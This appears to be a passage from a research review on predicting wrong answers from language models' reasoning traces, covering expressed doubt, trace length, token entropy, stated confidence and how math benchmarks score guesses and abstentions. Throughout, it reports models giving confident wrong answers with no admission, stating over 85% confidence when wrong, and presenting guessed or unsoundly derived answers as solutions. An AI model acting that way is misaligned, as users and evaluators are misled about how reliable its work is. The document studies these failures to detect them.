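| Text models, three tests | 51.4% | 65.3% | −13.9 points |
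| Vision models, three tests | 44.7% | 60.7% | −16.1 points |
| Seven frontier models, GPQA-Diamond | 51.5% | 74.6% | −23.2 points |

The text tests cover logic, mathematics and general academic knowledge. For the frontier models, the judge read only the visible responses, so that result measures doubt a user could see.

Expressed uncertainty had the lowest lift of any behaviour, but it only weakly predicts wrong answers. Among the text models trained to reason, it appeared in about 50% of traces with wrong answers and 35% of those with right answers. Flagging every trace that expresses uncertainty would therefore miss about half of the errors and raise many false alarms.

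Combining different kinds of models also hides part of the effect. For the vision models, the lift was −30.2 points among reasoning models and −24.8 among the others, but only −16.1 for the two groups together. Reasoning models expressed much more doubt but were also more accurate, so many of the doubtful traces in the combined data came from these models. This made the link between doubt and wrong answers look weaker than it was within either group.

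#### The judge saw the right answer

GPT-4o received the correct answer along with each trace, which could have influenced its judgments. The clearest case is the label "confidence calibration", which means the model's certainty matches the strength of its reasoning. Text traces with this label were right 99.6% of the time, compared with 20.0% of those without it.

A model that reasons badly, says that it is unsure and gets the answer wrong should be labelled well calibrated. But GPT-4o, the judge, gave that label to only 0.6% of the wrong traces, so the label nearly always meant that the answer was right. Nyandwi and colleagues point out that GPT-4o rarely gave it to right answers with flawed reasoning, so the label depends on more than the final answer. However, GPT-4o also decided which reasoning was flawed.

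The figures for expressed uncertainty are more trustworthy because doubt is visible in the wording. On a sample of 600 mathematics traces, three other judge models mostly agreed with GPT-4o about expressed uncertainty, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.71 and 0.79 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

Text models expressed uncertainty in 15.5% of the traces that the judge labeled sound and 44.9% of those it labeled lucky guesses, in which flawed reasoning led to a right answer. Doubt before a lucky guess counts as a false alarm in a measure of precision, even though the model had good reason for it.

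#### Hard questions and bad attempts

Nyandwi and colleagues had Qwen3-4B answer 250 problems from MATH-500 eight times each. They compared traces with and without expressed uncertainty on the same problem, to separate the difficulty of the problem from the quality of the attempt. For the reasoning version of the model, traces with doubt were about as accurate as traces without it, with an average difference of +0.6 percentage points (95% interval −2.1 to +3.4).

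This suggests that the model wrote about doubt more often on hard problems, but no more often in failed attempts than in successful ones at the same problem. Such doubt is still useful to someone who sees a single answer and doesn't know how hard the problem is, though it would not help them choose between several answers to the same problem.

Wang and colleagues, who also compared responses to the same question, did find more hedging in the wrong ones. The results may differ because Wang's team measured the density of hedging words, while Nyandwi and colleagues recorded only whether a trace contained any doubt. In another experiment, 55% of Qwen3-4B's reasoning traces on MATH-500 contained some doubt, so its presence may be too common to distinguish a good attempt from a bad one, even if its amount does. The two studies also used different models, so this explanation is a guess. The non-reasoning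 version of Qwen3-4B did show a difference, of −9.4 points.

In another experiment, Nyandwi and colleagues prompted the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B to express doubt at every step. Almost 98% of its MATH-500 traces then contained doubt, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 80.2%. On the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, accuracy fell from 58.4% to 46.3%. Having to express doubt constantly may distract a model or lead it to abandon correct steps, but the prompt changed several things about the traces at once. Because almost every trace contained doubt, its presence was also nearly useless as a warning of a wrong answer.

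### Where in the trace the doubt appears

Doubt usually starts well before the answer. In the reasoning traces that Nyandwi and colleagues sampled, the behaviours they tracked first appeared, on average, 27% to 35% of the way through, and the answer came at 79% to 94%. The model has most of the trace left to resolve its first doubt, so what happens afterwards is more informative than the doubt itself.

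In the *Stop Before You Fail* traces, when the final answer was right, confident phrases were denser than doubtful ones, and their density rose faster and faster towards the end. When the answer was wrong, doubtful phrases were denser and their density levelled off. Doubt in the middle of a trace is therefore a worse sign if confidence never overtakes it.

In one wrong answer to a 2025 AIME problem, for example, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B expressed doubt mid-trace about a specific contradiction that it had not resolved when it answered. In the problem, two perpendicular diameters divide a disk into quadrants, and 25 further chords each join random points in two different quadrants. The problem asks for the expected number of regions, which is 204. The model found a formula that gave 67, then tested the same approach on three chords and got about 4.33 regions, which it identified as wrong. It wrote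 "my approach is still flawed" and "this is getting too confusing". It eventually returned to 67 and concluded, "But given the time I've spent, I think the answer is 67."

Zhang and colleagues also report that doubt can predict failure much earlier. On 1,055 programming problems from the LiveCodeBench test, ConfDiff classified 97% to 100% correctly from the first 2% of each trace. If a trace has 50 stages, the first 2% is one stage, so the prediction depends only on whether that stage contains more doubt than confidence. Reasoning models often begin a trace by restating the problem, so such high accuracy is surprising and needs independent replication. On GPQA-Diamond, ConfDiff's accuracy was 71% to 88%.

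Such early warnings are difficult to use in practice because the length of 2% of a trace is known only once the trace is complete. A program that monitors a model as it writes would have to estimate the final length or use blocks of a fixed size.

New guesses late in a trace are another bad sign. Chen and colleagues found that hypotheses, which they define as tentative explanations or educated guesses based on limited evidence, tended to come later and with weaker justification in traces with wrong answers. The same was true of analogies with other problems. A late hypothesis leaves less room for testing, but it may also result from earlier failure, since a model that has already solved the problem has little need for a new idea.

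Human experts labelled fewer than 10,000 of the steps in this study, and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the rest. The automatic labels gave a mean difference of −0.041 between right and wrong traces for hypothesis generation, so it was more typical of wrong traces. The expert labels gave an interval of −0.048 to +0.018, which includes both the automatic estimate and zero, so they do not confirm a difference on their own.

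Length complicates any comparison of early and late doubt. In *AbductionBench*, Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026) studied tasks that require a plausible explanation for incomplete evidence, such as a diagnosis from a patient's symptoms. A judge model split the written reasoning into steps and scored 13 features, including expressed uncertainty, unresolved contradictions and when the tested model settled on an explanation. Within each dataset, longer traces were less accurate. To test whether late doubt itself predicts wrong answers, researchers would therefore need to compare traces of similar length.

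A model can also settle on an explanation too early. In one task from the same study, models received evidence about a cyberattack over four to six turns and named the most likely attacker after each turn. They rarely changed their first answer. The study didn't record reasoning traces for this task, but a model that settles this early may express little doubt later, even when its answer is wrong.

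## Wrong answers without an admission, and what other signals add

An *unannounced error* is a wrong answer whose trace contains no admission. A search for admissions misses these errors, and there seem to be many. By the earlier estimates, roughly three quarters of R1's wrong answers on Omni-MATH lacked the word "guess", and a similar share of gpt-oss-20b's wrong answers in *Stop Before You Fail* followed traces that ended with more confidence than doubt.

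Very hard questions do not stop models from answering either. The strongest public models consistently gave wrong answers, rather than none, to the ten research-level mathematics questions in the First Proof benchmark, according to *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026). This finding describes the answers users received, and some of the traces behind them may have contained admissions.

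### Right answers passed over, and false insights

Models sometimes write down the right answer in their reasoning and then give a wrong one. *The Metacognitive Bottleneck* tested 38 models from 2023 to 2025 on short Japanese children's riddles, many of which depend on a pun or on the parts of a written character. On 120 of the 201 riddles, human volunteers averaged 52.9% correct, reasoning models 17.6% and other models 7.6%. For the four models with usable traces, the researchers counted the wrong answers whose traces contained an accepted answer.

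| Model | Wrong answers | Right answer in the trace | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 122 | 48 | 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 157 | 48 | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 140 | 35 | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 172 | 9 | 5% |

The count relies on a literal text match, which misses right answers in other wording, so the researchers regard the shares as lower bounds. But the match could also count too many, since a model may write the right word without proposing it as the solution. Trace length may explain some of the differences between models. Gemini wrote most of its traces in English, at about 15 lines per riddle, while R1 wrote about 52 lines and had more chances to mention the answer.

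The study did not record whether the models also admitted to being stuck or guessing in these traces, so they may have done so in some of them. If a model does say it is stuck in such a trace, it may have found a good answer but failed to recognize it.

The same study describes *false insight*, in which a model reinterprets the riddle wrongly, appears confident, and treats the result as the solution. The study does not report how often this happens. A search for admissions would probably miss these errors, so a reader would have to check the solution itself.

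### Early commitment and persistent uncertainty

Doubt can also show up in the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens, whatever words it writes. One measure of this is entropy:

entropy = −Σ p × log p

Here p is the probability of each possible next token. The entropy is 0.69 if two tokens each have a 50% chance, and 0.06 if one has a 99% chance and the other 1%.

Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, used entropy and four similar measures to study when failure becomes detectable. They asked models to reason step by step through mathematics, science and programming questions, and calculated the average and peak of each measure over the first 128 tokens, over longer openings of up to 2,048 tokens, and over the whole trace. For each of these lengths, they trained a simple classifier to predict wrong answers.

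They scored the classifiers with *PR-AUC*, which summarizes how precise warnings remain as they catch more of the errors. Random warnings score the base rate of errors. If an opening part of the trace predicted errors better than the whole trace, they called the failures *committed*, meaning the model had settled early on a wrong approach. If the whole trace predicted errors best, they called the failures *persistent*, meaning the model had stayed uncertain throughout.

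Of 23 combinations of model and test, 14 fell into the committed group and 9 into the persistent group. (A few of the 23 come from splitting one test by difficulty.) The same model could appear in both groups. For example, gpt-oss-20b was committed on MATH-500 and persistent on GSM8K.

Thoria and colleagues report that their predictions held in 20 of the 23 cases, but this is weaker evidence than it appears. All 14 committed cases fit the prediction that an opening beats the whole trace, but they were classed as committed by that same criterion. Six of the nine persistent cases fit the opposite prediction, and the other three were too close to call. In the pooled results, the best opening's average advantage was only 0.013 in PR-AUC (95% interval 0.005 to 0.020), and choosing the best of several openings tends to inflate it.

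The labels also apply to a model's results on a whole test, not to single traces. Most committed failures plausibly contain no admission, and persistent ones plausibly contain more, but this is a conjecture because Thoria and colleagues did not examine the wording. Early tokens might also predict failure because the question is hard, whether or not the model has committed to anything. The probe in *Stop Before You Fail* predicted failure before the model had written any reasoning.

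If a model commits to a wrong approach, asking it again may not help, because it may give the same wrong answer each time. Still, agreement between repeated answers was the best single signal in this study. On GPQA Diamond, with 15 answers per question from each of three models, agreement had a PR-AUC of about 0.78, compared with about 0.42 for token-level uncertainty in one trace. Combining the two signals added 0.026 to 0.045, but none of these gains was statistically clear on its own.

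### The difficulty confound

An admission can predict errors simply because models more often say they are stuck or guessing when a problem is hard. In this invented example, a model attempts an easy problem and a hard problem 100 times each.

| Problem | Attempts with an admission | Of these, wrong | Attempts without one | Of these, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 | 1 (10%) | 90 | 9 (10%) |
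| Hard | 60 | 48 (80%) | 40 | 32 (80%) |
| Both | 70 | 49 (70%) | 130 | 41 (32%) |

When the two problems are pooled, an answer that follows an admission is more than twice as likely to be wrong as one that doesn't, but within each problem the admission makes no difference. An admission would therefore be a poor reason to discard an attempt at the hard problem and start again, since the next attempt would have the same 80% chance of being wrong.

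The best way to distinguish between the two explanations is to compare repeated attempts at the same problem. The two studies that did this, by Nyandwi and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, got different results for doubt in general. Neither separated admissions from weaker expressions of doubt, so neither shows whether "I give up" indicates anything about an attempt beyond the difficulty of the problem.

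Most of the other evidence compares different questions. This applies to Vanhoyweghen and colleagues' results for "guess" and "stuck", although difficulty alone is unlikely to explain R1's result on Omni-MATH. It also applies to *Stop Before You Fail* and to Thoria and colleagues' study, whose main test used one trace per question. Wu and colleagues ran R1 ten times on many of the radio puzzles but did not report a comparison between runs of the same puzzle.

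### Trace length

Trace length is the simplest alternative to a search for admissions. To compare it with other signals, researchers often use AUROC, which they can calculate by pairing every wrong answer with every right one:

AUROC = (pairs in which the wrong answer scores higher + half of the tied pairs) / all pairs

Suppose two wrong answers have traces of 9,000 and 4,000 tokens, and three right answers have traces of 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000. If we pair each wrong answer with each right one, the wrong answer has the longer trace in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC of trace length is 0.83 (chance is 0.5). AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so we can use it to compare signals on different scales, such as a token count and a percentage, but not to choose the threshold for a warning.

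Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, tested six open reasoning models, all built on Qwen2.5, on ten sets of questions. On average, the AUROC of trace length was within 0.02 to 0.03 of the AUROC of each model's stated confidence. They also counted occurrences of the 50 tokens that tend to appear where next-token entropy is high, including "maybe" and "wait". The table gives some results for OpenThinker2-32B, a model trained on R1's traces.

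| Questions | Trace length | Count of 50 high-entropy tokens | Count of "maybe" alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.814 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 0.795 | 0.789 | 0.771 |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 0.787 | 0.805 | 0.786 |
| SuperGPQA (harder, many subjects) | 0.616 | 0.628 | 0.619 |

Counting "maybe" worked about as well as measuring the length of the whole trace, although Devic and colleagues picked the best single token for each test after seeing the scores. Word counts and trace length also largely measure the same thing. Across all ten sets, the 50-token count averaged 0.738, and adding trace length raised this only to 0.739. This fits the earlier result for Qwen3-8B, where a count of hedges lost its predictive value after correcting for length.

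Length and stated confidence overlap less. Devic and colleagues put both on a common scale and added them. For the 32-billion-parameter models, the sum beat either signal alone in 110 of 120 combinations of model, prompt and test.

They controlled for difficulty by grouping 10,000 mathematics problems into levels assigned by another language model. Length still predicted errors within each level. This is a weaker control than repeated attempts at the same problem, because problems at the same level can differ in how hard they are for a particular model.

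A length bias in the reinforcement learning method behind R1 does not seem to explain why length predicts wrong answers. The method's original formula divides the penalty for a wrong output by the output's length, which may encourage long wrong answers. Devic and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model with this formula and with a corrected one. The average AUROC of length rose from 0.558 before training to 0.585 with the original formula and 0.591 with the corrected one, though both increases were small.

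Trace length predicts wrong answers less well on tests that a model mostly fails. For example, R1's traces on Humanity's Last Exam showed no pattern between length and accuracy, and Devic and colleagues found that length's AUROC fell on their hardest questions.

### The shape of token-level uncertainty

In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) studied how uncertainty changes over a trace. They calculated three measures at every token: the entropy, how firmly the model favored the token it chose, and an estimate of how well the training data supported that choice. They made the same calculations for the model's eventual answer. They summarized each of the six resulting curves by its average in the early, middle and late parts of the trace, its slope, and how closely it followed a straight line. A classifier then used these 30 numbers, called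 the *uncertainty trace profile*, to predict whether the answer was right.

| Model | AUROC on GSM8K | AUROC on ProntoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.783 | 0.799 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 0.758 | 0.550 |
| Qwen 2.5 (0.5B) | 0.807 | 0.519 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5B) | 0.786 | 0.672 |
| Qwen3 (0.6B) | 0.727 | 0.657 |

The paper's headline AUROC of 0.807 comes from Qwen 2.5 on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. For the same model on ProntoQA, a set of small logic problems, the profile did little better than chance. The best AUROC on GSM8K was still 0.801 with only the first 300 tokens of each trace, but 300 tokens may cover most of a short solution.

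Uncertainty was generally higher in wrong traces than in right ones, and it fell less as the traces went on. (The paper's discussion describes the slopes the other way round, but its abstract and feature analysis agree on this.) One measure, the estimated support from training data, reversed at the end and was higher for wrong final answers than for right ones. A model can therefore be uncertain during its reasoning and still reach a wrong answer with high estimated support, so certainty about the final answer doesn't guarantee that the reasoning was sound.

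One example shows how such a signal might catch an error that the wording does not reveal. Qwen3 was asked how much more likely one outcome of a die roll was than another, and correctly calculated the probabilities as 50% and 25%. It considered both the difference and the ratio, then used the ratio and answered 200% instead of 25%. When it chose the ratio, the uncertainty signal rose to about 2.4 times its average over the surrounding 200 tokens. But the trace had many other peaks, and the largest came at places such as the heading of the final answer, so a reader who did not already know where the mistake was might have missed it.

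Grünefeld and colleagues used one trace per question, so their results may partly reflect how hard each question was. They also removed traces that never produced an answer, about 10% of those from the two reasoning models. The model may have been stuck in some of those traces, so the study is a poor test of the signal in the cases where admissions would matter most.

### Stated confidence, with and without a second look

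Asking a model how sure it is requires no access to its trace or token probabilities. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking five sets of questions and asked them to state their confidence in each answer as a percentage. The models often stated more than 85% confidence when they were wrong.

The four models' calibration error was low on tests they mostly passed and high on tests they mostly failed. A model that stated high confidence on every test would show the same pattern. The correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −1 for Gemini and −0.69 for Claude, the best calibrated of the four.

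More reasoning improved calibration only when it also raised accuracy substantially. On GPQA, raising the reasoning effort of Claude and o3-mini from low to high increased average accuracy by 10.8% and reduced calibration error by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, accuracy rose only slightly and calibration error rose much more. The models also became more confident in their wrong answers.

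Two earlier papers had more favorable results. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models were consistently better calibrated than their non-reasoning counterparts. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found the same on tests that depend on reasoning, but less consistently on factual questions, where small models trained on example traces were often worse calibrated. These results don't contradict those of Mei and colleagues, because a model can be better calibrated than its non-reasoning counterpart and still be overconfident.

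Mei and colleagues then gave the models their earlier reasoning and answers in a new session and asked them to judge how likely each answer was to be right, without changing it. One question asked when the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a splash piece from Richard Serra. The model first answered 1961 with 75% confidence, but the right answer was 1969. In the new session, the model wrote that the reasoning relied on rough biographical guesses, and it lowered its confidence to 20%.

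Neutrally asking models to reconsider slightly increased the average calibration error, while asking them to look for flaws reduced it. Overall, taking a second look improved the calibration of o3-mini and R1 but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident.

Even where calibration improved, asking a model to find flaws may only have lowered its confidence in every answer, right or wrong. AUROC would test this, but Mei and colleagues did not report it. Devic and colleagues give an example of how far calibration error and AUROC can diverge. Their example model is right 70% of the time and states 60% confidence in every right answer and 50% in every wrong one. Its calibration error is 43 percentage points, which is poor, but its AUROC is 1, the highest possible score.

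### Checking an admitted guess by sampling continuations

None of these signals can confirm that an answer was a guess. A more direct check is to stop a trace at some point, let the model continue from there many times, and see how often it reaches the right answer. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, call this success rate the *potential* of the partial trace:

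potential at a point = continuations that reach the right answer / all continuations from that point

They generally used 128 continuations per point. If the potential rises from 10% to 60% after a step, that step contributed much to reaching the answer. If it stays near zero throughout the reasoning and jumps only when the model writes the answer, the reasoning did little to produce that answer.

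In one trace, Qwen3-0.6B wrote a long stretch of relevant-looking reasoning about a competition mathematics problem, but the potential stayed flat. The model then answered 80, admitting that its reasoning did not support this guess, though the number seemed likely. The guess was right, so the admission would count as a false alarm. But it accurately described how the model got its answer, since most continuations from just before the guess ended in wrong answers.

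Bachmann and colleagues counted such late jumps in correct traces on the 2024 AIME, excluding problems that a model always solved. The jumps occurred in 20% of these traces for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 10% for Qwen3-0.6B and none for Qwen3-32B. The researchers associate the jumps almost entirely with lucky guesses, only some of which the models admit. The count covers only correct answers, so it does not show how often guesses fail.

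The timing of an admission also matters, because the potential can fall and recover. Sharp drops occurred in 41% of Qwen3-0.6B's correct traces, often when the model pursued an approach that didn't work. A model that writes "I'm stuck" during such a drop may really be stuck at that moment and still solve the problem later.

Every continuation concerns the same problem, so differences in difficulty between problems cannot explain a change in potential along the trace. But the method takes a lot of compute, since checking 50 points in one trace with 128 continuations each requires 6,400 runs. It also requires knowing the right answer, so researchers can use it to study admissions but not to warn users about wrong answers to new problems.

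When an admitted guess is wrong, a low potential shows only that the model was unlikely to reach the correct answer. A better test of whether it was really guessing would count how often the continuations reach the answer it gave. If 120 of 128 continuations from just before "I'll guess" gave that same wrong answer, the model had in effect already settled on it, whereas dozens of different answers would suggest that it was guessing.

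## How mathematics tests record giving up and guessing

Most mathematics tests record whether an answer was right but not whether the model admitted to guessing it. They therefore record an admitted guess only as right or wrong. For example, on the problem about the regions of a disk divided by chords, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B found that its formula was wrong and then answered 67. The right answer was 204.

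*Answer-only grading* compares the final answer with a reference answer. A grading program would mark 67 as wrong, and would do the same for an answer with an arithmetic slip or an honest statement that the model had no solution. If the model had given up at the same point but happened to write 204, the program would have marked it as right.

In *proof grading*, an expert or another model reads the argument and would find that nothing in it supports a guessed number. *Formal verification* requires a proof that software can check, for example in Lean, so even a correct guess gets no credit without one.

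| What the model submits | Answer-only grading | Proof grading | Formal verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67, the guess it made | Wrong | Rejected | Nothing verified |
| 204, as a lucky guess | Right | Rejected | Nothing verified |
| 204, from an invalid derivation | Right | Rejected, if the grader notices the fault | Nothing verified |
| "I have no solution" | Wrong | Unsolved, with no false claim | Nothing verified |
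| Nothing, because it reached a limit | Wrong | Unsolved | Nothing verified |

Formal verification prevents incorrect proofs from counting as successes, but it reveals little about why an attempt failed. In FrontierMath Erdős, for example, the result would not have shown whether a model wrote "I give up".

### The chance of a lucky guess

If a question has *k* equally plausible answers, a random guess is right with probability 1/*k*. The chance that at least one of *N* independent guesses is right is

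1 − (1 − 1/k)ᴺ

| Form of the answer | One guess | 20 guesses | 1,024 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 50% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Four options | 25% | 99.7% | Over 99.9% |
| AIME integer, 0 to 999 | 0.1% | 2.0% | 64% |

Random guessing would get about 15 of 30 yes-or-no questions right, but only 0.03 of 30 AIME questions on average, because AIME answers are integers from 0 to 999.

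A model can improve these odds by doing a little work to rule out some answers. In the disk problem, each chord crosses one or two of the diameters, so the number of regions must lie between 54 and 379. Since AIME answers are integers, a model that worked this out would be guessing among 326 candidates instead of 1,000.

Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues (2026) collected 100 research-level questions from 49 mathematicians for *Benchmarks in Leipzig*. To rule out lucky guesses, they asked for "unguessable" answers, which a reader would have no realistic chance of guessing in several tries without working out the details. They acknowledge that several questions turned out to have very few possible answers.

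This matters more when a model gets many attempts. In one stage, three models each attempted every question 20 times, and a question counted as solved if at least one attempt was right. If a question had five plausible answers, 20 random guesses would solve it 98.8% of the time. For 19 of the questions it solved, Claude Opus 4.7 was right in at most 3 of its 20 attempts. Some of those correct answers could be lucky guesses, and others could come from sound derivations that the model rarely completes, but comparing final answers can't separate the two.

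### Right answers from invalid steps

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines right answers reached through unsound reasoning. In one problem, the model had to find all pairs of functions *f* and *g* that satisfy a given equation for every positive integer *n*. It tried two simple pairs, which failed. It then wrote the correct pair, *f(n) = n* and *g(n) = 1*, without deriving it. It checked the pair only for *n* = 1, and its argument that no other pair works contained a calculation error. The model never described the pair as a guess, and its solution would get full marks if only the final answer were graded.

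The researchers call such a jump to a correct result a *miracle step*. Four annotators with mathematical training examined answers from a version of Qwen3-4B trained with rewards for correct final answers. They sorted the unsound answers into six types.

| Type of error | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | 34 | Dividing by *x* without checking that *x* is not zero |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 |
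| Generalizing from a few cases | 21 | Testing *n* = 1, 2 and 3, then claiming a rule for all *n* |
| Miracle step | 21 | Writing *x* = 1003 after confused working, with no justification |
| Unverified assumption | 18 | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral |
| Error that does not affect the answer | 15 | Finding *x* = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|*x*\| |

Only the miracle steps, 16% of the total, closely resemble an unexplained guess. A model that neglects a precondition, for example, may have derived most of the answer correctly.

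Annotators also checked a larger set of 859 right answers from this model and a second version trained to reason more rigorously. They judged the reasoning unsound in 304 of them (35%), and the share varied greatly between tests.

| Test | Right answers checked | Unsound | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 316 | 44 | 14% |
| AIME 2024 | 71 | 29 | 41% |
| AMC 2023 | 236 | 107 | 45% |
| OlympiadBench | 236 | 124 | 53% |

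Larger models made the same kinds of error, but less often. Mang and colleagues tested these models on 32 questions where every right answer they had found from the small model relied on unsound reasoning. The reasoning was unsound in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The researchers picked these questions because they invite unsound solutions, so the rates are probably higher than on ordinary tests. They note that o4-mini often shortened its working, which made its solutions harder to judge.

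#### The effect on scores

Mang and colleagues compared two scores on the 2024 AIME. *Pass@1024* is the share of problems that a model gets right at least once in 1,024 attempts, and the *verified* version also requires sound reasoning. The model trained on final answers scored about 58% on pass@1024 and 26.7% on the verified version, a difference of 31.2 points.

A program that picked random integers from 0 to 999 would be expected to score 64% on the same measure. The model's attempts cluster around particular answers, so it was not guessing at random, but ordinary Pass@1024 on the AIME is weak evidence of whether a model can solve the problems.

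The verified score has its own errors because Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the reasoning. Annotators considered 93 (24%) of the 388 solutions that Gemini called unsound to be sound, although Mang and colleagues write that Gemini makes very few spurious accusations. These errors make the verified score too low. Gemini also accepted 9 (3%) of the 304 unsound solutions, which can make the score too high because one accepted solution is enough for a problem to count as solved. If a problem had 20 unsound solutions with right answers, a judge with a 3% chance of accepting each one would accept at least one of them 46% of the time.

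#### Recalled answers

A right answer without a derivation may come from memory instead of luck. Mang and colleagues made the model give only a final answer and collected its 64 most likely answers to each problem. Depending on the test, these included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems. By comparison, 64 different integers picked at random from the AIME's answer range would include the right one only 6.4% of the time. The right answer was among the model's 64 for 83% of problems where its reasoning had miracle steps and 63% of those where its reasoning was unsound in other ways.

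The researchers think the model had probably seen some of the problems and answers in training, but they acknowledge that the evidence is only correlational. The model could also estimate an answer's rough size from the question. In either case, a model that wrote "I'll guess" could be correctly reporting that it hadn't derived the answer, even though the answer was much more likely to be right than a random number.

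### What proof graders and formal checkers record

Proof graders usually record an argument's faults but not the model's comments on it. The guidelines in *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a study of model-written proofs, list common faults such as proving only special cases, calling steps obvious without justification, and skipping calculations. If a model wrote "I can't prove the general case, so I'll assume it", a grader using this list could record the missing case but would have no specific label for the admission.

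Some prompts instruct models to admit when they don't have a full solution. *Discover and Prove* (2026) describes a system for proving theorems in Lean. One of its prompts forbids guessing and states that a right answer from flawed reasoning counts as a failure. A model without a full solution is told to say so and present only the significant partial results it can prove. If the model follows these instructions, a grader can distinguish an honest partial result from a failed proof.

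Automatic checking without a formal language can reject good proofs as well as guesses. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to check proofs step by step. In three runs, the checker failed to validate a valid proof. Specialists in that area take for granted that semisimple Lie groups are linear, which is not true in general. The study found that an unguided checker could easily treat this unstated assumption as a flaw.

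Lean removes this ambiguity by requiring explicit assumptions, but a list of verified proofs may not show how often a system gave up. *On Some Problems from the Kourovka Notebook* (2026) reports that Aristotle, a formal reasoning agent from the company Harmonic, solved eight problems from a well-known group theory collection. The paper also describes Aristotle's "propensity to give up on open problems" as a recurring hurdle. The eight verified solutions don't show how many attempts ended this way, and the researchers had chosen problems that seemed tractable.

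### Systems that return no solution

First Proof released its first round of ten research-level mathematics questions in February 2026. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee found that the strongest public models gave wrong answers to these questions instead of none, while Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, Aletheia, returned no solution to four of them.

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026) describes Aletheia as a combination of an advanced Gemini Deep Think model, heavy computation and tools such as web search. One component proposes solutions and another looks for flaws in them. Aletheia revises or restarts a solution that fails this check. Google DeepMind (2026) says that Aletheia "can admit failure to solve a problem" and that this made researchers' work more efficient.

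In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of Aletheia with different base models. Both returned candidate solutions to the same six problems, and mathematicians then assessed those solutions.

| Problem | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 9 and 10 | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Correct | Misinterpreted the question |
| 7 | Critically flawed | Correct |
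| 8 | Inadequate | Correct, according to 5 of 7 experts |
| 1, 3, 4 and 6 | No solution | No solution |

Nine of the 12 candidate solutions were correct, if the disputed one counts. The reported total of six solved problems counts only the better solution to each problem, which Feng and colleagues chose using their own expertise. A mathematician with only version A's output would have had four correct solutions and two incorrect ones. Aletheia's abstentions reduced the number of wrong answers, but some of the solutions it did give were still wrong.

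The "no solution" results also combine different events. Feng and colleagues say that Aletheia either wrote "No solution found" or returned nothing within the time limit, but they do not report how often each happened. Version B's result on problem 3 seems to be a third kind. According to their report's appendix, version B submitted a solution, but a separate Gemini 3 Deep Think check removed it as wrong. The user would have received no proof in any of these cases, but the agent abstained only when it wrote "No solution found".

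Grading was more uniform in the second round. Nature reports that the First Proof team ran the models itself and had 30 mathematicians vet the answers, whereas it had not officially verified the February results. One entrant, *ProofCouncil* (2026), submitted solutions to nine of the ten problems, and referees accepted six with at most minor revisions. A seventh made partial progress, and referees rejected the other two.

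ProofCouncil submitted nothing for the remaining problem because OpenAI's API repeatedly timed out, so the missing answer is not evidence either way about whether the system was stuck. ProofCouncil scores 60% if the problem is counted as a failure and 67% if it is left out.

### Timeouts, output limits and reruns

Tests need a rule for scoring attempts that end without an answer, and that rule can change a model's score. In the first stage of the Leipzig benchmark, Stump and colleagues reran a model up to three times if it timed out or produced an error, and recorded the result as incorrect after three failed attempts. They limited output to 128,000 tokens for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and to 64,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They ran Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini below maximum effort because higher settings caused too many timeouts.

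The stage with 20 attempts per question separates missing answers from wrong ones. Each model made 2,000 attempts.

| Model | No answer | Wrong answer | Right answer | Share of given answers that were right | Questions solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 611 | 346 | 1,043 | 75% | 75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,168 | 426 | 406 | 49% | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 694 | 1,012 | 294 | 23% | 44 |

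Claude solved slightly more questions than Gemini but gave more than twice as many wrong answers. A ranking by questions solved does not show this difference, which would matter a great deal to a user without a reference answer. Stump and colleagues do not report how many of the missing answers were timeouts, errors or abstentions.

Reruns can also make one model look more likely to answer than another. In a later stage, Stump and colleagues reran GPT-5.5 Pro whenever it failed to answer, but did not do the same for Gemini 3.1 Pro Deep Think. GPT-5.5 Pro ended up with 300 answers out of 300, while Gemini gave no answer in 50 of its 300 runs. The researchers therefore warn against comparing the two directly.

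In September 2026, nine configurations of newer models had one attempt each, with reruns after timeouts or errors. Of the 100 questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 41, got 18 wrong and returned nothing for the other 41, even after a rerun. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 with tools for running code, but only 68 without them, because it used up its token budget on repeated web searches. Its lower score therefore partly reflects the test's setup rather than its mathematical ability.

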